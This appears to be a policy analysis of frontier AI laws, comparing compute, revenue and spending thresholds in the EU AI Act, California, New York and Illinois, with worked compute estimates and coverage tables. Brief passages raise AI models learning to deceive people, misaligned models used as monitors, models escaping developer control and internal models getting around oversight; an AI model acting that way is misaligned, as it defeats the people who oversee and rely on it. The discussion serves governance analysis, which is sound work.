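In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because the student learns from worked answers rather than entirely from raw text, it can gain ability with much less compute than the teacher needed. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* notes that AI companies often make the cheaper versions of their flagship models this way, and that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's outputs.

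Suppose the teacher is developer A's model, which took 4 × 10^26 operations to train, and that it has 500 billion active parameters. The student has 49 billion.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Student pretrains on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Teacher writes 1 trillion tokens of answers (forward pass only, so 2 × N × D) | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Student trains on those answers | 0.3 × 10^24 |
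| **Total for the student** | **5.7 × 10^24** |

The student used about a seventieth of the teacher's compute, which puts it below both the European and the American thresholds. The Commission expressly excludes the teacher's own training from the student's total. It counts the compute used to generate the trillion tokens of answers if they are private, but not if someone posts them on the internet. A developer that buys the answers through an online interface may not know how large the teacher is, and would then have to guess the figure in the second row.

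The compute used to train another model counts toward the threshold if a developer starts from that model's weights or merges them into its own, but not if the developer trains on that model's answers. This distinction makes the rule easier to administer, since a company knows whose weights it has loaded, while any recent collection of web text contains some AI output. But it has little to do with danger. A model trained on another's answers is usually less capable overall, yet it may do well on the narrow set of tasks that its developer, or someone misusing it, cares about.

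### Reinforcement learning and the changing recipe

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that the AI Act's threshold might miss abilities gained this way unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. Six months later, the Commission adopted roughly that interpretation in guidelines that count later training. The American statutes also mention reinforcement learning by name, so the gap is smaller than the paper suggested.

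Part of the remaining problem is deciding which computation to count. Suppose the 49-billion-parameter model pretrains on 23 trillion tokens (6.8 × 10^24 operations), then produces 20 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and learns from the best 5 trillion. Learning from them takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations, for a total of about 8.2 × 10^24. Producing all the attempts takes another 2 × 10^24, which raises the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The Commission's approach to private synthetic data counts the discarded attempts, so the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. California's statute does not specify whether a developer near its 10^26 threshold must count them.

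The harder problem is that two models trained with the same total compute can differ widely in what they can do, and the threshold treats them the same. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's error falls as pretraining grows, which is much of the reason for treating compute as a stand-in for ability. But a developer that finds a particularly good set of training problems may get a large improvement from a modest amount of reinforcement learning.

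### Computation at the time of use

A model can also give better answers when it uses more compute to produce them. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they reply, and a user can run a model many times and keep the best answer. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 49-billion-parameter model takes about 10^14 operations. Reasoning for 100,000 tokens takes about 10^16 operations, and a thousand such attempts take about 10^19.

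A developer's training compute total is the same whether customers ask for quick replies or spend heavily on each question, even though the model's ability in practice depends partly on how much they spend. The expense gives some protection against poor attackers but little against rich ones. If the developer later uses the long, expensive answers as private training data, the EU guidelines require it to add the compute used to produce them to the training total.

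### Falling compute needs

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 ÷ log r years. An ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 after about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or after about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold.

| Years later | Compute needed, threefold fall a year | Compute needed, sixfold fall a year |
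|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

On Heim and Koessler's cost estimates, a tenfold fall in the compute needed would cut the chip cost from about $70 million to about $7 million, even if chip prices stayed the same. Developer I, the small laboratory with 5 × 10^24 operations, could match the general ability of today's 10^26 models without spending more than it does now. This would take 2.7 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one.

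Pistillo and colleagues concede that algorithmic progress could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. California's legislature similarly acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. If the rates in the table are even roughly right, this could happen within the current decade.

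### How many models are above each line?

A given level of ability costs less to reach over time, but spending on the largest models keeps growing, so the number of models above any fixed threshold also rises. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, and forecasts the number of such models to the end of 2028.

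| Threshold | Epoch AI's estimate, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The Stack reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might qualify. These figures are from April 2025 and are surely too low for December 2026.

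Kumar and Manning begin with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold yearly growth in the total compute used to train models between 2017 and 2023 and a separate forecast of 3.4-fold yearly growth in compute for AI. They give the forecast three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. They then assume that 40 per cent of the compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent for 2027 and 2028.

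They divide this compute among models using 296 entries from Epoch AI's database of notable models for 2017 to 2023. In those years, the models in each tenfold range of training compute together used roughly 8 to 12.6 times as much compute as those in the range below. If the factor were exactly ten, there would be about as many models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as between 10^24 and 10^25. As the largest training runs grow, whole groups of models therefore exceed a fixed threshold, and more models do so each year than the year before.

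The forecast could overestimate or underestimate the law's workload. The database includes only notable models, and Kumar and Manning don't count modified versions, so the count may be too low. But some of the models they count will never reach the European or American market. Their data also end in 2023, before reinforcement learning and long reasoning took a large share of developers' compute. The forecast counts models rather than companies, and one laboratory may release several in a year, so 81 models above 10^26 could mean a few dozen developers or fewer.

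A fixed compute threshold can become too low under one of Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier" and, in the same year, too high under the other. If lawmakers want to cover only the cutting edge, the threshold becomes too low because dozens of ordinary models will cross it. It becomes too high if they want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, because developers can now use less compute to build models with the abilities that originally worried lawmakers.

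### What New York took out

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models in the bill it passed in 2025. Alston & Bird say the bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Cooley places the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer instead, but also says the bill included distilled models. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the purpose was to keep companies such as DeepSeek covered by the law.

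The March 2026 amendment removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million test. Governor Kathy Hochul had stated her objection in general terms, writing that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The American Prospect reports that she proposed replacing the entire bill with text close to California's. Legislators resisted and won back some of what they had lost (City & State, 2025), but the law still largely uses California's language.

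The two clauses were therefore most likely dropped because California's law had no equivalent, not because anyone had concluded that distilled models were safe. Still, there was a reasonable case against the distillation clause. Enforcers would have had to prove where a student model's training data came from, and the clause would also have covered many of the small, cheap models that companies make from their own flagships.

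A Chinese developer whose own training passes 10^26 is covered if its model operates in New York. Like any American developer, though, it can now distil a model below that figure and stay outside. Two accounts of the change are therefore too sweeping. A source told Transformer, "They just let China off the hook," and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the talks who said that requirements for future models from foreign developers like DeepSeek had been removed.

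Dropping the cost test, by contrast, widened the bill's coverage. Like the final text of SB 1047, the original bill covered a model only if it met both the compute and cost tests. If the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, the $100 million test would have exempted some models right at the compute threshold.

### Is the threshold only a filter?

Defenders of compute thresholds acknowledge most of these failures. Pistillo and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, treat a threshold as a first filter that triggers further scrutiny, and they want a way to update it. The Commission likewise calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one available for now.

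This is a good answer to complaints about harmless models that cross the threshold. In the EU, a developer can use test results to argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The American laws offer no such appeal, but above the threshold they mostly require assessment and disclosure, which are forms of scrutiny. Complying would take some staff time for Developer C, whose enormous model translates manuals.

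The answer is much weaker for models below the threshold, and most of the failures above involve such models. The distilled student, the model that reasons for hours, and the newcomer's efficiently trained model do not reach the second stage through the filter. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate such a model, and its scientific panel can alert it to one. But the Act's main test compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, which the Commission says is not a fixed level of ability. A model trained with little compute might therefore not meet this test even if it had the dangerous abilities that leading models had two years ago. The Commission would then have to rely on other criteria, such as the model's reach.

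A threshold can still cover the original model when it misses a copy made with less compute, and covering the original may be the better defence. New abilities tend to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a regulator who finds a dangerous ability in a model trained with 10^26 operations has about two years before other developers can reach it from scratch with 10^25. The regulator can use that time to prepare hospitals and software companies or to update the law. Distillation shortens this time, because other developers can start copying the original as soon as it is on sale.

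The notice is also less useful when officials cannot act on it. SB 53 gives no official the power to designate a model trained with less than 10^26 operations. New York's new office can write rules to implement the RAISE Act, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so the legislature would probably have to vote again to lower it.

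## Should the law count the model or the company?

Under the EU AI Act and the three American state laws, a company takes on frontier duties by training, or starting to train, a large enough model. In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier safety law should instead apply to a developer based on a feature of its business, such as its annual spending on AI research. This approach, called entity-based regulation, is common in American banking and insurance.

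### The case against counting models

They argue in part, as others have, that training compute predicts ability less well than it used to. Their example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered.

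Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can keep the definition of training compute up to date. Lawmakers would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all use of a model counts as training if it keeps learning after release. A developer's largest model might also discover a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a small but powerful model. A law could cover the small model because the large one contributed to it, but someone would have to decide how much of the discovery was due to the large model and how much to the engineers. Lawmakers can settle these questions, but different states may settle them differently. So far, the three states have copied each other's laws closely enough to avoid this.

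Another option is to regulate any model that shows a dangerous ability. Capability tests come too late for such a rule to cover training, and researchers don't yet agree on how to measure these abilities. The rule would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in their own models, since finding one would bring new duties. This last objection seems the most convincing, because the public still depends heavily on developers' own tests.

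### The case against counting uses

A law could instead regulate how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The duties fell on developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a company posting a job advert on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advert.

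HB 1709 shows that a use-based law can be very burdensome, but it was about discrimination, and a law limited to a few catastrophic uses could be much lighter. The better objection to use-based laws is that the companies using a model can't do much about some frontier risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, these companies probably won't notice, and they may be the ones it deceives.

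### Risks from a company's conduct

Some dangers come from how a developer runs its business rather than from the features of any one model. A developer might fail to protect an algorithmic secret, which a foreign government could then use to build powerful models of its own. The developer might also hire a saboteur because it didn't vet staff properly, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

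Other dangers come from combining models. A developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may be as dangerous as one large model, even if none of them comes near a compute threshold. A developer that uses a misaligned model to monitor its own security, or to train the next model, can spread the misalignment through everything it builds.

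Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with financial services. What a drug company does after shipping a pill usually won't make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate each product. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so it makes more sense to regulate the bank. They see frontier AI as closer to banking, since new attacks on a widely used system keep appearing and the developer has to keep responding. The comparison works better for closed models than for open-weight ones, because the developer's later conduct matters much less once people have downloaded the weights.

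*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many authors include both Ball and Ramakrishnan, reaches a similar conclusion about audits. It argues that an auditor who tests one component in isolation can easily misjudge the whole organisation, and that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

This is a good argument for duties that cover the whole company, but it doesn't settle which companies should have them. California already combines a model-based trigger with some company-wide duties, such as an internal channel for safety staff to raise concerns. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this hybrid as a sensible intermediate step, although it still has the problems of counting compute.

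Company-wide duties also reduce the need to decide what a "new model" is. In California, a substantially modified model needs a new transparency report, so a developer that changes its models constantly has to judge which changes are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies report at regular intervals and whenever they make a decision likely to increase capability greatly or add a serious risk. Someone still has to judge what counts as great or serious, but that judgement is more closely tied to danger than a judgement about how much a model has changed.

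### Revenue and spending tests

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A law could instead count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

The three state laws use their $500 million annual revenue threshold only to decide which developers above 10^26 operations have the heavier duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns.

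Anthropic (2026) proposed a different test in its Advanced AI Framework, a set of recommendations published in June and aimed mainly at the US federal government. A developer would have duties if it met this condition:

training compute above 10^25 FLOP, **and** (AI revenue above $500 million a year **or** AI research and development spending above $1 billion a year)

The revenue figure would rise with inflation, and a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, starting in 2027.

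The compute threshold in Anthropic's test is ten times lower than California's, but the financial threshold probably determines which companies are covered in most cases. Heim and Koessler's cost estimates imply that any company spending $1 billion a year on AI research can easily afford a training run of 10^25 operations, so the compute threshold mainly exempts companies that spend heavily on many smaller models.

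Anthropic had earlier suggested a lower revenue threshold. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, the proposal set the thresholds at about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending.

### How to count affiliates

A revenue test needs a rule about corporate groups, or a large company could avoid it by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales. California's definition, which the legal site Counsel Stack reproduces, adds together the gross revenues of the developer and its affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party, directly or through intermediaries.

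Suppose a laboratory with $200 million in revenue belongs to a retailer with $2 billion. California counts both companies' revenue, so the laboratory is a large frontier developer. If the retailer owned only a small stake and had no control, its revenue would not count, however much it had invested. The definition gives no percentage at which ownership becomes control, so it could be hard to decide whether a large minority investor's revenue counts.

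The scope provisions in Anthropic's framework have no affiliate rule. Under a literal reading, a group that spends $1.6 billion on AI research could split it equally between two sister companies and stay below $1 billion in each. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to deal with such tricks, as they already do in other fields. Labour law, for example, has a test for whether several companies are really one enterprise. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They are probably right, but copying California's definition would be easier than relying on a court.

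### Four firms under four tests

Four invented firms show how much the choice matters.

| Firm | Largest training run (FLOP) | Group revenue | AI revenue | AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Funded laboratory with no sales | 2 × 10^26 | $0 | $0 | $1.5 billion |
| Conglomerate with a small AI unit | 1.2 × 10^26 | $60 billion | $50 million | $300 million |
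| Distiller | 6 × 10^24 | $40 million | $40 million | $30 million |

The model-only test comes from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would require developers of any model above 10^26 operations to submit the model to the Department of Energy for testing before release. The bill has no revenue condition, unlike the upper tier of the rules in California, New York and Illinois.

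| Firm | Model only | Compute and group revenue | Anthropic's test | Research spending only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funded laboratory with no sales | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conglomerate with a small AI unit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Distiller | No | No | No | No |

California's revenue test and Anthropic's test classify the funded laboratory and the conglomerate differently. The laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year trying to reach the frontier, while the conglomerate is a minor developer owned by a very rich group. Anthropic's test is better for watching the companies most likely to build the next dangerous model. In California, the laboratory would have only the lower-tier duties and would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring them.

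The conglomerate still has a model above 10^26 operations, but only the model-only test and California's test impose their main duties on it. A lawmaker who worries more about the model than its owner would consider this a serious gap in the spending tests. The conglomerate's AI revenue could also be hard to measure, because Anthropic's scope provisions don't define "AI-derived revenue", and a company that adds AI answers to its search engine could argue for a wide range of figures.

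None of the four tests covers the distiller. Removing the compute condition wouldn't change that, because the firm's revenue and spending are far too low. If the firm grew to $600 million in AI revenue with the same model, it would meet the financial condition in Anthropic's test, but the compute condition would exempt it.

### Does money measure danger?

Revenue shows how easily a company can pay for compliance, but it isn't obvious why it should determine whether the public needs protection. *More on SB 53*, a 2025 newsletter post, makes this objection to California's law, pointing out that a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean start-up built it. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a similar complaint in a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They wanted the law to address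 "model risk, not developer size". But they also asked for lighter penalties and time to correct violations, so they were not simply seeking more protection for the public.

The usual argument for a revenue threshold is that duties should be proportionate to a company's resources. A company with $4 billion in revenue can easily afford a compliance team, while a start-up might have to dismiss researchers to pay for one. Revenue also gives some indication of how widely a company's systems are used. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a fault in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could cause great harm even if the model had no catastrophic abilities. But the case for a revenue threshold fails for open-weight models, which can have millions of users and earn their developer nothing.

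The trade associations also relied on Bommasani and colleagues, who had advised California against thresholds based on a developer's size. That advice is narrower than the letter suggests, because it warns against "customary developer-level metrics" that take no account of how the AI industry works. Gross revenue is such a metric, but spending on AI research is much more relevant to a safety regulator. The warning therefore applies more strongly to California's test than to Anthropic's or the one in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute.

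Revenue also lags behind capability. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a laboratory with no earlier sales could release an extremely capable model in January and stay in the lower tier until the following January. A spending test would apply sooner, because a developer has to pay for chips and researchers before it has a model. Counting planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would make the test apply even earlier.

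Any sharp threshold may also discourage growth. *More on SB 53* cites France, where some duties begin at fifty employees, and warns that such thresholds can reduce the number of companies that grow large enough to challenge incumbents. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year and a company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. A company with revenue just below $500 million would need another $50 million in sales to recover the cost. This might matter to a slow-growing business, but a laboratory whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about seven weeks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a high threshold to help competition overall because it spares start-ups the cost, and for frontier AI they are probably right.

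The most serious objection to company tests is that they miss small developers of dangerous models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. A company test worsens this problem by also excluding large models from small developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan largely concede the point. They say that if dangerous abilities spread widely, entity-based rules will still be necessary for the most advanced developers but may not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They therefore recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure. The second half of Anthropic's framework takes the same approach, with measures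 to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the capability comes from. Such defences would help against the distiller, but they take years to build.

### When incumbents propose the line

Several of these proposals come from companies the rules would govern. According to ARI, each of the three leading American developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic has also drafted a bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on Politico's reporting, says the company had been showing it to members of Congress by mid-October 2026. A spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, so it presumably uses a similar coverage test.

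Supporters see Anthropic as a responsible company trying to bind its competitors as well as itself. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and other laboratories already did. It warned that without a law, competition could tempt laboratories to weaken their safety programmes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft federal bill "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done.

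Critics say Anthropic is choosing its own rules. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) notes that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. ARI argues that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them, and adds that all three leading developers have already retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments.

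The coverage test shows little sign of self-interest on Anthropic's part. Anthropic would be covered under any of these versions. California's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million as a concession to the bill's opponents, and a higher threshold mainly exempts Anthropic's smaller competitors. The spending condition would cover well-funded rivals that have no sales, but they are not the companies that most need an exemption.

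The critics have a better case about the rules for developers the draft does cover. The government could block a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Below that level of danger, developers would still have to test their models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation, so Mother Jones goes too far in concluding that the government could not regulate such models. However, the draft's grounds for blocking a model omit automated AI research, which the June framework also lists among its main risks.

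Two other parts of the draft would help Anthropic more directly. Only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That would probably prevent another directive like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said in June that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own framework. It is doubtful that the draft meets that condition, because it sets a high bar for blocking a model.

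The draft is at an early stage and competes with other proposals. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* lists the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt dangerous deployments, and a Senate draft from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Bullock praises Anthropic's draft but considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

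## Which developers remain outside, and how much do they matter?

A developer may have no duties because the text of a law doesn't cover it, or it may have duties that nobody can enforce. People who complain about Chinese developers often confuse the two. A legislature can fix the first problem by amending the law, but a better definition won't help California's attorney general collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

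### Laboratories with money but few sales

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, and the company raised billions of dollars in its first year without putting a product on sale. A company with no sales would be in California's lower tier even if it had trained the largest model in the world.

New York's original test could have counted such a laboratory as a large developer. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the test covered companies that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, regardless of revenue. ARI's blueprint would return to a spending test, covering developers above 10^26 FLOP that spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

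Safe Superintelligence has published neither its training compute nor its revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a lower-tier frontier developer or not a frontier developer. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that file disclosure statements, but a company below the revenue threshold doesn't have to file one.

### Models below the compute thresholds

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

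| Model | Developer | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in estimate | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (China) | Open | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 144.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 |
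| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | Closed | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 144.9 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | Open | No estimate | – | 151.6 |

On these figures, only Grok 4 exceeds the American threshold, and the four open models with an estimate are below the European one too.

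Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out. It scored within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a reduction that large would have taken about two years. The ratio is very rough, because the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap heavily. Still, a regulator who expects two years' notice before smaller training runs catch up may get much less.

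Outsiders cannot be sure that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than 10^25 FLOP. The model would reach that threshold if Epoch AI's estimate were too low by a factor of about 1.7, which is possible because the EU total includes compute used to generate private synthetic data that outsiders cannot see. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in the table, has no public compute estimate.

A law can also cover a company without covering all its models. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer's safety framework has to address only its frontier models. OpenAI therefore has no framework duties for gpt-oss-120b and, if the speculative estimate is right, none for GPT-5 either. The Act encourages developers to report serious incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to.

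### Chinese developers of open-weight models

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, according to INNOQ's *Article 2*. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai therefore have duties under the Act if they offer their models there. Article 53(2) exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Epoch AI classes the licence of Kimi K2.5 as unrestricted but that of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, as restricted, so Moonshot may have the exemption for one and not the other. This matters little for safety, because the exemption only removes paperwork and never applies to models that pose systemic risk.

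The American state laws have no open-source exemption. California defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. Chinese open-weight developers are outside these laws, as far as anyone can tell, because their models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

| Law | Model below 10^25 FLOP | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Obstacle to enforcement |
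|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lower tier, without most documentation duties | Upper tier | The Commission can order a withdrawal, but copies stay on users' computers |
| California | Not covered | Covered, with civil penalties only if group revenue exceeds $500 million | The attorney general would have to collect from a company with no American assets |
| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Not covered | As in California, plus a disclosure statement for the upper tier | As in California |

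Most of these developers fall outside the American rules, while the European rules cover them but are hard to enforce against them. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25 might not bring in Kimi K2.5, and if it did, California would also struggle to enforce its rules against the model's developer.

By contrast, Alibaba sells online access to Qwen3-Max instead of giving away the weights. If the estimate for the model is right, it falls in the upper tier of Europe's rules. Alibaba also has shares listed in New York and cloud customers abroad, so it would have a lot to lose from a fine or a sales ban. The main obstacle to enforcement is that some other developers have nothing abroad to lose and can't take back what they have released.

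The reach of the state laws is in some doubt. New York's Act requires a link to the state, while California's law does not. MultiState suggests that this requirement could help New York's Act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, the constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes regulating foreign developers through their customers. Developers would register their most advanced models, and businesses would face penalties for buying a model or its services without checking the registration. A foreign developer that wanted American customers would then have to register. This should work well for models that companies sell, but Hadfield leaves open whether it should apply to a business that downloads a model and runs it only for itself.

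### Companies that modify or host a model

Fireworks and Together, two American companies, run open models for paying customers. Epoch AI's data include results for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 run on Fireworks and GLM-4.7 run on Together. The three state laws define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, so a company that only runs one is not covered. Some proposals target hosts because, unlike with Moonshot, a regulator could enforce rules against them very easily.

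The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* probably doesn't allow hosts to be fined for failing to file a disclosure statement, because it requires only large frontier developers to file one. The penalty clause could be read to include hosts, since it allows a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in the state without filing the required statement. The Act never defines a large frontier model.

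Companies that retrain someone else's model are nearly as free of these rules. In 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese political censorship and published the result. Such retraining normally uses far less than one-third of the original compute, the threshold at which the European Commission would treat Perplexity as the developer. Perplexity's purpose was harmless, but someone could use the same method to remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

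An opponent of the Illinois bill made the opposite complaint in CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, arguing that small companies adapting large open models would typically fall within the definition. This reading is weak in California, where a developer must itself have used the compute or intend to. It is more plausible in Illinois, where the definition omits that wording and the compute total includes the original training run. An earlier Illinois amendment had a clause on modified and derivative versions, but the final definition does not include it. Even if covered, a small company would face no civil penalty for breaching the lower-tier duties.

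Lawmakers could have written a broader rule. Colorado's SB 205, which covers discrimination by AI systems, extended developers' duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*.

### Models that stay inside the company

The EU AI Act leaves open whether it applies to a model that a company uses only for its own work. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) introduces this question with the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it.

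The text is awkward because it treats systems and models differently. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models made and used solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release.

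Pistillo thinks the provisions are consistent. On his reading, the Act applies to a model once a company starts using it internally, unless its only purpose is research, but not to the work before that. The Act would then cover a model that helps the legal department and writes production code. It might not cover a model used only to help design its successor, although many researchers worry most about that use. The European Commission's guidance says only that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before release.

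The gap is smaller for a model that the company eventually sells than for one that never reaches the market. Pistillo notes that upper-tier developers must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a covered model's life, including during development.

California's SB 53 mentions internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, but only in the framework and summaries it requires of large frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, but not until it deploys a model. A well-funded laboratory with no sales and no release would therefore never have to publish anything about its model's risks. It would still have to report critical incidents, but would face no civil penalty under the law if it didn't.

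This combination is probably the largest gap in the American texts. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody outside such a laboratory knows what it has built. ARI says there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds in internal use before the public has access to them, and it would define deployment to include internal use.

### Military and academic work

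Article 2(3) of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*) excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, no matter who operates them. The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion much narrower. For example, the French developer Mistral announced a partnership with the defence company Helsing in 2025. A system that Helsing sells only to armies would be outside the Act, but Mistral's general-purpose models remain covered because it also sells them to civilians. The boundary is less clear for police and border agencies because, as Verfassungsblog points out, national security is hard to separate from public security.

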